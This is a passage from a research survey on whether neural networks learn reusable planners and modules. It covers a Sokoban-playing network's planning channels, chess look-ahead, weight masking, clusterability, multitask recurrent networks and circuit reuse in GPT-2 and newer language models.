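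Only four channels, one for each direction, pass the next move to the final block of weights. That block has about 800,000 of the network's 1.29 million weights, yet Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a readout of 135 parameters that chose the same move 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. With this readout, the rest of the network could work on larger grids, and it solved some levels with three to four times the area of those in training. The part that forms plans can therefore work without the part that originally turned them into moves. The replacement also shows that training was far from finding the shortest network, since most of the weights do a job that 135 parameters can do fairly well.

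Separate input weights detect walls, boxes and targets, and eight of the 96 channels mainly record where the targets are. To that extent, the network represents the board separately from the plan. But the input weights feed every layer on every pass, and they write walls directly into the plan channels as negative numbers. The DRC's map of obstacles is therefore partly inside the plan, whereas the route-finder in the town program reads a list of streets that exists whether or not anyone asks for a route.

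The rules of movement are even harder to separate from the planner. A kernel that extends "right" by one square encodes the fact that a push moves a box one square to the right. The kernel is therefore part of a world model, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, but the network also uses it to search for a route. If a new version of the game moved boxes two squares per push, an engineer would have to rewrite the planning kernels, because there is no separate table of rules to edit.

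The network's preference for short routes isn't located in a separate part either. The researchers put two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the researchers left the long route three squares short instead, the network chose the short one. Normally it chooses the shorter route because that route connects first. The preference comes from how fast plans spread, and the plan channels contain no measure of length that an engineer could reverse.

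This matters for the claim by Taufeeque and colleagues that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned optimizer. The 2024 study found no representation of each plan's value and tentatively concluded that the network does not search. Later work found competing routes, backtracking and a mechanism for choosing between routes, which together are good evidence of search. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for that is weaker. The 2025 paper treats the strength of a route's activity as a learned value, although it acknowledges that this value ignores the penalty for each step.

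### Giving the planner a new goal

Wentworth's key test for general-purpose search is whether one can give it a new goal. The DRC passes a limited version of this test. Targets are in different places in every level, and the network that Taufeeque's team trained receives each square of the board as a single pixel. Moving a target changes two pixels, and the network plans for the new position. However, every goal it can receive this way is to put a box on each target. The picture can't be used to specify that all the boxes should line up along a wall, or that the player should reach a square without disturbing any box.

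A stronger test would write a goal into the network's memory without changing the picture. The closest experiment, in the 2024 study, used a probe for the next target to redirect the network, which worked in 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% at best. This is only weak evidence that the network lacks a separate goal input, because the choice of the next target may be a result of planning, in which case the experiment altered the planner's output. The picture also kept supplying the original targets on every pass.

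A more informative version would add a false target to the channels that record targets while hiding the real one from the input weights. If the network then planned a complete route to the false target wherever the researchers placed it, those channels would be a goal input in Wentworth's sense. If only a few nearby squares changed, the network would probably be reading its goal from several places.

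### Look-ahead in chess

Research on chess gives some evidence that look-ahead also develops in a different kind of network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner's team studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This network proposes a move directly from the position. The team analyzed only tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering future moves and that the network solved.

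Jenner's team replaced the network's activity at individual squares to see which squares affected its choice, disabled some of its attention heads (components that move information between squares), and trained probes to predict future moves. All three methods gave evidence of look-ahead. But the team followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not establish how the network computes it, so they did not claim that the network searches, by which they mean comparing alternatives.

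*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends this work. It finds that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves. The network uses similar internal mechanisms for different distances into the future, which would be a form of reuse within one game. However, its behaviour varies a great deal with the position, so the look-ahead is less like a routine that the network calls the same way every time.

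*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same three methods to what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still play a move that the mechanism does not support. A researcher who studied only the moves would miss the mechanism, and might overestimate its influence after finding it.

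### Local patterns that look like planning

A network can also choose good moves and describe a plan without much sign of internal search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models trained with reinforcement learning to play noughts and crosses on a three-by-three board. In one example, the strongest model writes out what each player will do next and chooses an optimal move, but it gets the contents of the rows wrong. In another, it again chooses an optimal move but claims that the board has two noughts and one empty square, when it has one nought and six empty squares. The paper interprets this as the model using features in the prompt rather than searching from the actual position.

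The first example is a weak test of planning because no one needs to look ahead to choose well. Only two squares are empty. Under the usual rules, if the model is playing crosses, its move completes a row immediately. If it is playing noughts, both available moves lose, so both are optimal.

These models show that a written plan is poor evidence of a planner, but they are not clean examples of a network made of local rules. The DRC is more instructive on that point because its planner consists of local rules, with each kernel relating a square only to its neighbours. These rules amount to planning because the network applies them repeatedly and stores the results, so a wall at one end of a route can change the first push at the other. If the network applied them only once, without memory, they would be ordinary heuristics about nearby squares.

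### What reuse across tasks would require

If each level counts as a task, the DRC already uses one planner for hundreds of thousands of tasks. But its designers built in much of this reuse, since a convolutional network applies the same kernel at every square and the DRC runs the same layers on every pass. Where the design didn't require reuse, the network reused less. It has separate kernels for up, down, left and right, although a short program could define one push and rotate it. It also has 20 channels for box movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the extra channels help plans spread faster and keep near and distant moves separate. This fits Vendrov's argument that training makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation and puts little pressure on the program to be short.

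Evidence for a separate planner would have to come from one network that performs tasks with different rules. Suppose a network plays both Sokoban and Boxworld, a game in which the player must collect keys in the right order. Researchers could use Sokoban alone to locate the weights that form plans, then disable them. If the network uses the same planner in both games, it should also lose the ability to choose keys in Boxworld but still make moves that need no planning. Disabling an equal number of other weights should do less damage.

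They would then need to show that the planner accepts goals from either game through the same small set of channels, including combinations that never occurred in training. The design would also have to allow two separate planners, because otherwise the architecture alone might explain any sharing.

Guez and colleagues tested the DRC design on Sokoban, Boxworld, a simplified Pac-Man and several Atari games, but they trained it on each game separately. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC that plays the Pac-Man game. Because these networks have separate weights, such results could show that training finds similar planners in different games, but not that one network can use the same planner for all of them.

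## Small networks trained on several tasks: specialisation and reuse

Some researchers have trained a single network on up to 20 tasks, or on one task that needs the same operation twice. These tasks are too simple to need a world model or a planner, but they have known parts, such as adding two numbers or remembering a direction. Researchers can therefore check whether each part has its own place in the network, and whether there is one copy of it or several.

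Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, test neural networks for specialisation and reuse. Specialisation means that a network uses different weights for very different operations. Reuse means that it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same operation. The town's table of turns has specialisation without reuse.

### Learning a mask

The researchers freeze the weights of a trained network, then look for a small subset that can still perform one operation, such as addition. A mask specifies which weights to keep and sets the others to zero. Even a network with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, so the researchers train the mask by gradient descent instead of trying them all.

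Every weight gets a score l, which determines the probability of keeping it:

P(keep) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ).

The scores start at about 2.2, which gives each weight a 90% probability of being kept. In each training step, the researchers draw several masks at random from these probabilities and run the masked network on examples of the operation. Training raises a weight's score if keeping the weight reduces the errors. A choice between keeping and removing a weight has no slope to follow, so gradient descent uses the slope of a smooth approximation. A penalty proportional to the sum of the scores pushes all of them down, so only the weights needed for the operation keep high scores. The final mask keeps every weight with a probability above one half.

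The mask can't rescale weights, because rescaling might make the network perform a new operation. Removing weights could in principle do the same, so Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking about half of a network and leaving the rest unmasked. Performance usually fell only a little, so the masked layers were still compatible with the unmasked ones. The exception was an oversized network, which may have combined several redundant ways of computing the answer.

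If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that the operation doesn't need, and two operations appear to share more than they do. The researchers therefore raise the penalty until a mask for the whole task starts to reduce performance, then lower it slightly.

### Two adders where one would do

To test for specialisation, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, depending on an instruction. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the layers next to the inputs and outputs than in the layers between them, so the networks were partly specialised. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which explains some of the low overlap. Even if every addition weight also helped with multiplication, the two operations would share only 26% of the weights that either used.

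When the researchers kept only the addition weights and asked for a product, a feed-forward network tended to give the sum. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that addition and multiplication were more entangled in the LSTM.

The test for reuse used only addition, again modulo 100. The network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A short program would define addition once and call it twice. A feed-forward network can't use one adder for both pairs at the same time, so it received the pairs in separate runs. The LSTM received both pairs together, but it had several steps and could have added one pair after the other.

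| Weights kept | Sum tested | Feed-forward network correct | LSTM correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the mask for a + b | a + b | 100% | 100% |
| Those in the mask for a + b | c + d | 1% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | a + b | 20% | 2% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | c + d | 94% | 100% |

A random guess is right 1% of the time. The weights for one sum were useless for the other, and removing them did little or no harm to accuracy on the other sum, so the networks had learned two separate adders. An LSTM that received the pairs one after the other gave nearly the same results.

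To check that masks can detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the middle layers received the same signals for both. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. This control also shows that one adder was enough for both pairs, although training had not produced that solution.

The researchers attribute this to routing. To use one adder for both pairs, a network has to convert c and d into the form in which the adder receives a and b, then send the result to a different set of outputs. A programming language does this with a function call. In a standard network, the weights have to both move and transform the data, and they found that networks rarely learn to move data without changing it. Sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were the same.

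### Spare room and duplicate parts

The researchers next trained a network on a series of tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits. Once the first layer has unscrambled the pixels, the remaining layers can do the same work for every task. The researchers froze the weights that each task used, but they reset the first layer for each new task so that it had free weights to learn the new unscrambling. Even so, each new task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones while the network had free weights. Sharing rose only when a layer ran out of free weights, which happened first in the small output layer.

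This bears on the argument from compactness, because a network with spare room learned the same thing again, while a full one reused what it had. Csordás and colleagues also observed that networks too small for their task tend to share more weights. A size limit can therefore produce reuse, but ordinary training of a large network doesn't impose such a limit. The researchers could also produce sharing in the later layers without a shortage of room, by starting each new mask with a probability of about 88% for weights already in use and 27% for free ones. However, this requires knowing in advance which tasks should share.

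Duplicate parts may also affect how a network handles new combinations. In one experiment, an LSTM and a transformer learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. The researchers then trained masks on a subset of the commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every kind of combination. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply, and in the LSTM the mask removed almost half of the output weights for "jump". The subset contained all the rules, so a network that applied one rule for "twice" to any verb should have kept what it needed for "jump twice". Both networks apparently had weights for particular combinations, even though they had performed well on all of them before the masking.

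Image classifiers also had specialised weights, although researchers expected them to rely heavily on shared features. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed only for the class "airplane", the network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

### Clusters in the wiring

Training a mask requires someone to name an operation to look for. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, instead look for groups of units that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. They treat each unit as a node in a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. They then divide the network into 12 groups and calculate the normalised cut, or n-cut:

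n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / total weight at the group's units).

The n-cut adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group. A connection inside a group counts twice in that group's total, once at each end. If a single connection joins two triangles, each triangle has seven connection ends, one of which leads to the other triangle. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Dividing by the number of groups gives the average share, which is 14% here. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut would take too long in a large network, so Filan and colleagues approximate it with a faster method called spectral clustering.

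A few very large weights can produce a low n-cut, wherever they are. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and divided the shuffled network into groups again, repeating this 50 times for each trained network. Shuffling changes only where the weights are, so only their arrangement can explain a difference in n-cut between the trained network and its shuffled versions.

The table gives average results for feed-forward networks. Pruning removed 90% of a network's connections, dropout switched off random units during training, and the L1 penalty increased the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights.

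| Task and training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Handwritten digits, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Handwritten digits, unpruned, with L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Two images of the same digit, pruned | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Sum of two different images' digits, pruned | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
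| 512 polynomials, pruned | 8.01 | 9.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Random images with random labels, pruned | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

Most of these networks were reliably easier to divide into clusters than shuffled versions of themselves, but the clusters were weak. With an n-cut of 8.35, about 70% of a cluster's connection weight still leaves the cluster, compared with 77% after shuffling. A module in Wentworth's sense would need a much narrower interface with the rest of the network.

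Large image classifiers gave similar results. All six tested had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, although for one the difference was small (4.13 against 4.19). Small convolutional networks usually did no better than their shuffles.

The L1 penalty is a kind of connection cost, and connection costs produced modules in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks. Here the penalty lowered the n-cut before pruning from 10.02 to 9.06, but shuffling the weights lowered it much further. The penalty therefore changed the sizes of the weights in a way that makes a network easier to divide, but the arrangement of the weights made the network harder to divide.

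Some results suggest that clusters follow the parts of a task. A network that adds the digits in two images can process each image separately, and the arrangement of its weights lowered the n-cut much more than when both images showed the same digit. The 512 polynomials are a better model of a policy for many tasks. They are all the possible sums of nine terms, such as 1, x and x²y, so each term occurs in half of the outputs and a network could compute it once for all of those outputs. These networks had a large gap between the n-cuts of the trained and shuffled weights, but Filan and colleagues did not check whether any cluster computed a term.

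The random images are noise with arbitrary labels, so the task has no parts to separate. The networks in the table memorised all 3,000 images and still became about as easy to divide as networks trained on real digits. When the set was too large to memorise, the trained networks were no easier to divide than their shuffled versions. Clusters therefore seem to accompany learning of any kind, including pure memorisation, and may not correspond to parts of the task.

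Filan and colleagues also trained networks on two unrelated tasks, recognising digits and counting lines. They expected that a network with a separate region for each task would have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either task alone. The networks trained on both tasks had an n-cut of 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. They doubt that this result generalises, because the line images were very artificial.

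### Whether the clusters have functions

The same research group later tested what the clusters do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed one cluster at a time from a single layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing 19 random groups of the same size in that layer. They call a cluster important if removing it lowers accuracy by an unusually large amount.

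In VGG-16, a large image classifier, removing a cluster identified from the wiring did about 50% more damage on average than removing a random group. In a similar network trained on smaller images, removing a cluster did only about half as much damage as removing a random group. Even there, more clusters were unusually important than chance would predict, so the method found some important groups, although the typical cluster was not important.

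The researchers also generated images that excite a whole cluster as strongly as possible. In VGG-16, these images excited their clusters about 10 to 15% more strongly than images generated the same way for random groups excited those groups, which suggests that units in a cluster respond to related features. The difference could exceed a factor of two when the researchers formed clusters from units whose activity rises and falls together, but that method partly guarantees the result.

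Few clusters were specific to particular classes. Removing a cluster usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. A cluster may therefore detect something useful for recognising many classes, such as a texture, but the tests don't show what it detects or how clusters work together. Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to choose groups for closer study.

### Imposing separate modules

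Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, build a network from two modules and ask whether training gives them separate functions. Each module has 25 recurrent units and receives an image of one digit. The correct answer depends on both digits, but the modules could find it by each recognising its own digit and exchanging a single bit that encodes whether a digit is odd or even.

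The researchers varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. With full connections inside each module, the modularity score Q is (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which can't exceed 0.5. They measured specialisation by training classifiers to read each digit from each module, switching off one module, and checking how much a module's activity changed when only one digit changed.

Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, which researchers would normally call very modular. At a Q of 0.4, about 70 connections run in each direction between the modules. Identifying a digit takes only 3.3 bits, so these connections can easily carry each module's digit to the other. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost all of these connections were gone.

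Specialisation also depended on the task. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one was nearly enough to know the other. It was stronger when one module received digits and the other received letters.

When both modules received both images, whether they specialised depended mainly on their size. Large modules each learned to recognise both digits, and the modules divided the work only when they were too small to do that. Csordás and colleagues' networks also shared weights only when their capacity was limited. In both experiments, a size limit reduced duplication, which supports the argument from compactness on this point. But Béna and Goodman had already divided the network into two modules, so their experiment can't show that a size limit would create the division.

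They also found that specialisation changes while the network runs, depending on when information arrives and how much can pass between the modules, so a measurement at one moment may mislead.

### One network, many tasks

The best evidence of reuse comes from recurrent networks trained on tasks that neuroscientists use with animals. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 20 related tasks and found clusters of units that took part in tasks with similar requirements. Switching off a cluster lowered performance only on a group of related tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained similar networks on 15 tasks to find out why (*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, 2024).

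In every task, the network receives a direction on a circle, through one or both of two channels, and must respond with a direction. A fixation signal indicates when to wait, and a rule input specifies the task. In MemoryPro, the stimulus disappears and the network later responds in the same direction, while in MemoryAnti it responds in the opposite direction. DelayPro and DelayAnti are the same except that the stimulus remains visible. Other tasks require the network to respond immediately, to sort directions into two categories, or to compare two stimuli.

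Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the inputs stay the same. They call the fixed points and the activity around them a dynamical motif. In MemoryPro, the important motif is a ring of fixed points, with one for each direction. The stimulus moves the network's activity towards one part of the ring, and the activity stays there after the stimulus disappears. When the fixation signal ends, the ring rotates so that the activity's position on it affects the outputs.

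To test whether two tasks share a motif, the researchers change the rule input from one task's value to the other's in about 20 small steps and track the fixed points. For MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring moves smoothly from one task to the other. While the stimulus is visible, the rule input sends the activity in opposite directions in the two tasks, but the network then uses the same ring in both to store the coming response. Two category tasks likewise share a pair of fixed points that store the category of the first stimulus.

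DelayAnti did not appear to share a motif with ReactPro, a task with an immediate response. The relevant fixed point jumped to a different place partway along the path between their rule inputs. A smooth path is good evidence that two tasks share a motif, but a jump is weaker evidence that they don't, because another path between the same inputs might be smooth.

### Removing a shared motif

To connect motifs with units, Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli at each stage of each task. Units that were active in similar computations formed clusters. For instance, one cluster was active during delayed responses, and another when the task required a response in the opposite direction.

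Switching off the delayed-response cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally, but the ring barely rotated towards the outputs. Switching off the cluster for opposite directions left the fixed points of MemoryPro nearly unchanged. These experiments are direct evidence that tasks reuse motifs. They also explain Yang and colleagues' results, because removing a cluster affects every task that uses its motif.

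It is less certain whether the clusters are modules. The threshold separating clusters is arbitrary, and for each of the two kinds of memory the researchers had to switch off two neighbouring clusters together. They also did not measure how much information passes between clusters, and any unit could connect to any other.

The clusters also depend on the type of unit. In most of these networks, a unit's activity can't be negative, and the researchers also penalised activity. They argue that under these conditions, the best way to keep motifs from interfering is to give them different units. Networks whose units could have positive or negative activity had similar motifs, but these were spread across the same units, as if two features had been replaced with their sum and difference. The two motifs can still be separate, but switching off units one group at a time would not separate them.

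### Learning a new task from old parts

If motifs are reusable, the network should be able to combine them in a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze all the weights and trained only a new rule input. In a network with 256 units, this trains 256 numbers and leaves 65,536 recurrent weights unchanged. The networks learned MemoryAnti quickly.

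Pretraining on only DelayAnti and MemoryPro worked about as well as pretraining on all the other tasks. DelayAnti provided the motif for opposite directions and MemoryPro provided the ring. After pretraining on DelayPro and MemoryPro, which don't involve opposite directions, the networks learned slowly and with variable success. Even then, they reused the ring and only had to learn a new way to process the stimulus.

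Two tasks that required deciding whether stimuli matched had motifs unlike those of any other task. Training the rule input alone was less successful on these two tasks than training the whole network.

The rule input is fairly close to the goal input in Wentworth's definition of search, because a new value makes the network combine old parts in a new way. However, the rule input stays on throughout the task and affects the whole network, whereas a program that calls a function sends it only the inputs for that call.

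### When a network shares

Csordás and colleagues' networks learned the same addition twice, while Driscoll and colleagues' networks reused one ring attractor across many tasks. Much of the difference is probably due to how information had to be routed. The two additions had separate inputs and outputs, but Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks all used the same ones, so a network could reuse the ring without first moving information to it.

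The 15-task network also contained an example of each pattern. Two of its tasks differed only in the channel that carried the stimulus. Separate clusters processed the two channels, and switching off one cluster impaired the tasks that used its channel. After that stage, the information came together and both tasks used the same ring.

Two tasks can use the same inputs and outputs without sharing motifs, as DelayAnti and ReactPro show. Driscoll and colleagues still found shared motifs in networks almost ten times larger and without noise, so sharing does not always require a shortage of room. They suggest that tasks share motifs because they consist of the same subtasks, and perhaps also because of how gradient descent learns. Shortness may therefore matter most when the information would otherwise need rerouting.

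These comparisons involve simple tasks and small networks, and several newer projects extend them. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) includes the 15 tasks among its test cases for methods that infer a network's dynamics. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) studies two monkeys that switched between three related tasks to see whether brains also reuse parts, and its title implies that they do. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) considers both brains and networks, and argues that using what tasks have in common helps a brain cope with the many tasks it learns.

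None of the measures in these studies can establish a module with a narrow interface on its own.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight mask | A set of weights that is enough for a chosen operation | Operations that nobody chose to test, and spare copies that the mask removed |
| Inverted mask | Whether one operation still works without another's weights | Partial sharing, since the test suits only completely separate sets of weights |
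| n-cut compared with shuffled weights | Groups with stronger internal wiring than chance would produce | Whether the groups have different functions |
| Removing a cluster and random groups of the same size | Groups that the network depends on | What a group computes, and groups with a backup elsewhere |
| Images that excite a whole cluster | Units that respond to related features | Whether the network uses those features for a separate subtask |
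| Reading each digit from each module | Where the network holds the information | Whether the module uses it, and changes at other times |
| Variation in each unit's activity across tasks | Clusters of units that are active in similar computations | Motifs that are spread across the same units |
| Following fixed points from one task to another | Motifs that two tasks share | Sharing that appears only along another path, and computations without fixed points |
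| Training only a new rule input | Whether existing parts are enough for a new task | Where those parts are, and whether they are separate |

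## Language models: circuits used by more than one task

A language model translates, adds numbers and recalls facts with a single set of weights, and its input and output are text in all of these tasks. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice, probably because the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, so a language model should be less likely to learn the same operation twice. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention heads copy information between tokens' vectors, and MLP blocks transform each token's vector separately. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it, so a component that helps with one task is already connected to the components that perform the others.

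### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Activation patching finds these components by comparing two prompts that differ slightly and have different answers. For example, two prompts both begin with Matthew and Robert having fun at school. The first ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the answer is "Matthew". The second ends with "Matthew gave a ring to", so the answer is "Robert". Researchers run the model on both and store every component's output. They then rerun the second prompt, replacing one attention head's output with the stored output from the first. If "Matthew" becomes more likely, the head carries information about which name to choose.

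That head might affect the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching separates these effects by holding the later components at their stored values, except for the ones whose response is being measured. Researchers start with the heads that affect the answer directly, then look for the heads that affect those, and continue backwards through the network.

Another method, ablation, sets a component's output to zero or to its average value and measures how much accuracy falls. Testing components one at a time is slow in a large model, so automated methods use gradients to estimate every component's effect at once. In 2025, Anthropic researchers developed attribution graphs, which apply a similar estimate to features, the patterns of activity that a separately trained network extracts. Each graph shows which features led to the output on one prompt.

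### Names and colours in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model that is very small by current standards, with about 350 million parameters.

One task was the choice between Matthew and Robert, known as indirect object identification. In the other, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always preferred the right name in the first task. In the second, it always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

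In the names task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this information to make later heads, called mover heads, attend less to "Robert". The mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the answer, so the model answers "Matthew". A "negative mover" head also directly makes "Robert" less likely.

In the colours task, many of the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice. Content-gatherer heads then carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the mover heads favour the pencil's colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing randomly among three colours. Blocking three randomly chosen heads in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%.

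Together, the two circuits contain 32 heads, 25 of which (78%) are in both. The names circuit also has three inhibition heads and the negative mover, and the colours circuit also has three content gatherers.

The four heads that only the names circuit uses are active in the colours task too, but they don't help. The inhibition heads, for instance, spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and redirecting only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

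The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours, and the negative mover lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. The change in the mover heads is better evidence. Once the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended less to those colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the names circuit. The inhibition and mover heads therefore work together in the same way in both tasks, even though the model doesn't normally make good use of this in the colours task. This is good evidence that the model reuses a small operation that selects one of several items in the prompt and copies it.

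### What to compare an overlap with

The figure of 78% is the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This measure is called intersection over union, or the Jaccard index. Some studies instead divide by the size of the smaller circuit. The colours circuit has 28 heads, so by that measure the overlap would be 25/28, or 89%.

Two randomly chosen circuits that each contain K of a model's N heads share K²/N heads on average. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) sets K close to the square root of N, so that random circuits share about one head. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, random circuits as large as those for names and colours would share about two, far fewer than 25. But important heads may be concentrated in the same layers whatever the task, so even unrelated circuits could share more heads than random ones.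 The 2026 paper therefore also runs a test that takes layers into account.

Merullo and colleagues also made a more demanding comparison, between unrelated tasks. Of the 18 components in the circuit that GPT-2 Medium uses to fill in a plausible end year in a sentence about an event, only three were also in the names circuit and four in the colours circuit. Of the 16 components in the circuit for naming a country's capital, four were in both the names and colours circuits. These four were mover heads, which copied the name of the city into the answer. The overlap with unrelated tasks is 17% to 25% of the smaller circuit, compared with 89% for names and colours. Mover heads are therefore useful in at least three tasks, but the whole circuits are not interchangeable.

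The overlap was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the answer in each task. The names and colours tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads in both lists were mover heads. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more possible routes from input to output. If so, a larger model may perform the same operation with different heads in different tasks, which is closer to Csordás and colleagues' two adders than to reuse.

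### Newer models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the names task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

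They did this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and again with single neurons in the MLP blocks. The table gives results for EAP-IG, one of two gradient-based methods they used.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when they removed a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
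| Overlap (IoU) with the circuit that the other method found for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Removing a task's circuit of heads and blocks usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, but removing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Comparison with random sets is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is specific to its task. The circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and even unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions shared many components.

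In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Each block contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could use different neurons and still count as sharing the block. The other three components were attention heads. One mainly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. The model seems to need these shared components for almost any task.

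Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is a strong objection to inferring a module from the amount of overlap between circuits, but a weaker one to the GPT-2 study, which left MLP blocks out of its main comparison, included unrelated tasks, and predicted how an intervention would affect later heads.

Removing a neuron circuit mostly harms its own task, but few of the same neurons recur from one example of the task to the next. If two sums use largely different neurons, there may be no single "addition circuit" for another task to reuse. Features might have been a better unit of analysis than neurons, but preliminary results with features in Gemma 2 2B were similar.

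Addition was the one clear exception among the heads and blocks. In a stricter version of the test, Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one circuit of a pair. Removing those specific to addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. For most tasks, removing the components specific to one task's circuit hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself.

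*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for versions of the same task that differed in details such as syntax. The average overlap between versions ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. The paper counted shared connections instead of components, so these figures are not directly comparable with Li and Subramani's, but they show that an overlap of 0.5 can be high even for two versions of one task.

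*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuit overlap between tasks with overlap within a single task. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for any two text-judging tasks shared about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of the data for a single task overlapped at least as much. This supports the view that the tasks share components, but it doesn't establish which step they share.

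Tasks can share components because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this possibility in its own comparison, where both tasks require a yes or no answer. The shared components might weigh evidence, or they might only turn a result into "yes" or "no".

A head shared by two tasks does not necessarily do the same thing in both. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two ways of prompting a model to do the same task, and found that the two prompts shared 73% of the heads the paper associates with the task. The shared heads also produced the same outputs under both prompts. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, and when they used the same head, its outputs often differed. Researchers therefore have to check what a shared component contributes to each task, as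 well as whether it is in both circuits.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Li and Subramani found less overlap between the circuits that two methods identified for one task than between the circuits that one method identified for two tasks. The choice of method can therefore affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Part of the difference between methods may be due to error, but a task may also have more than one correct circuit.

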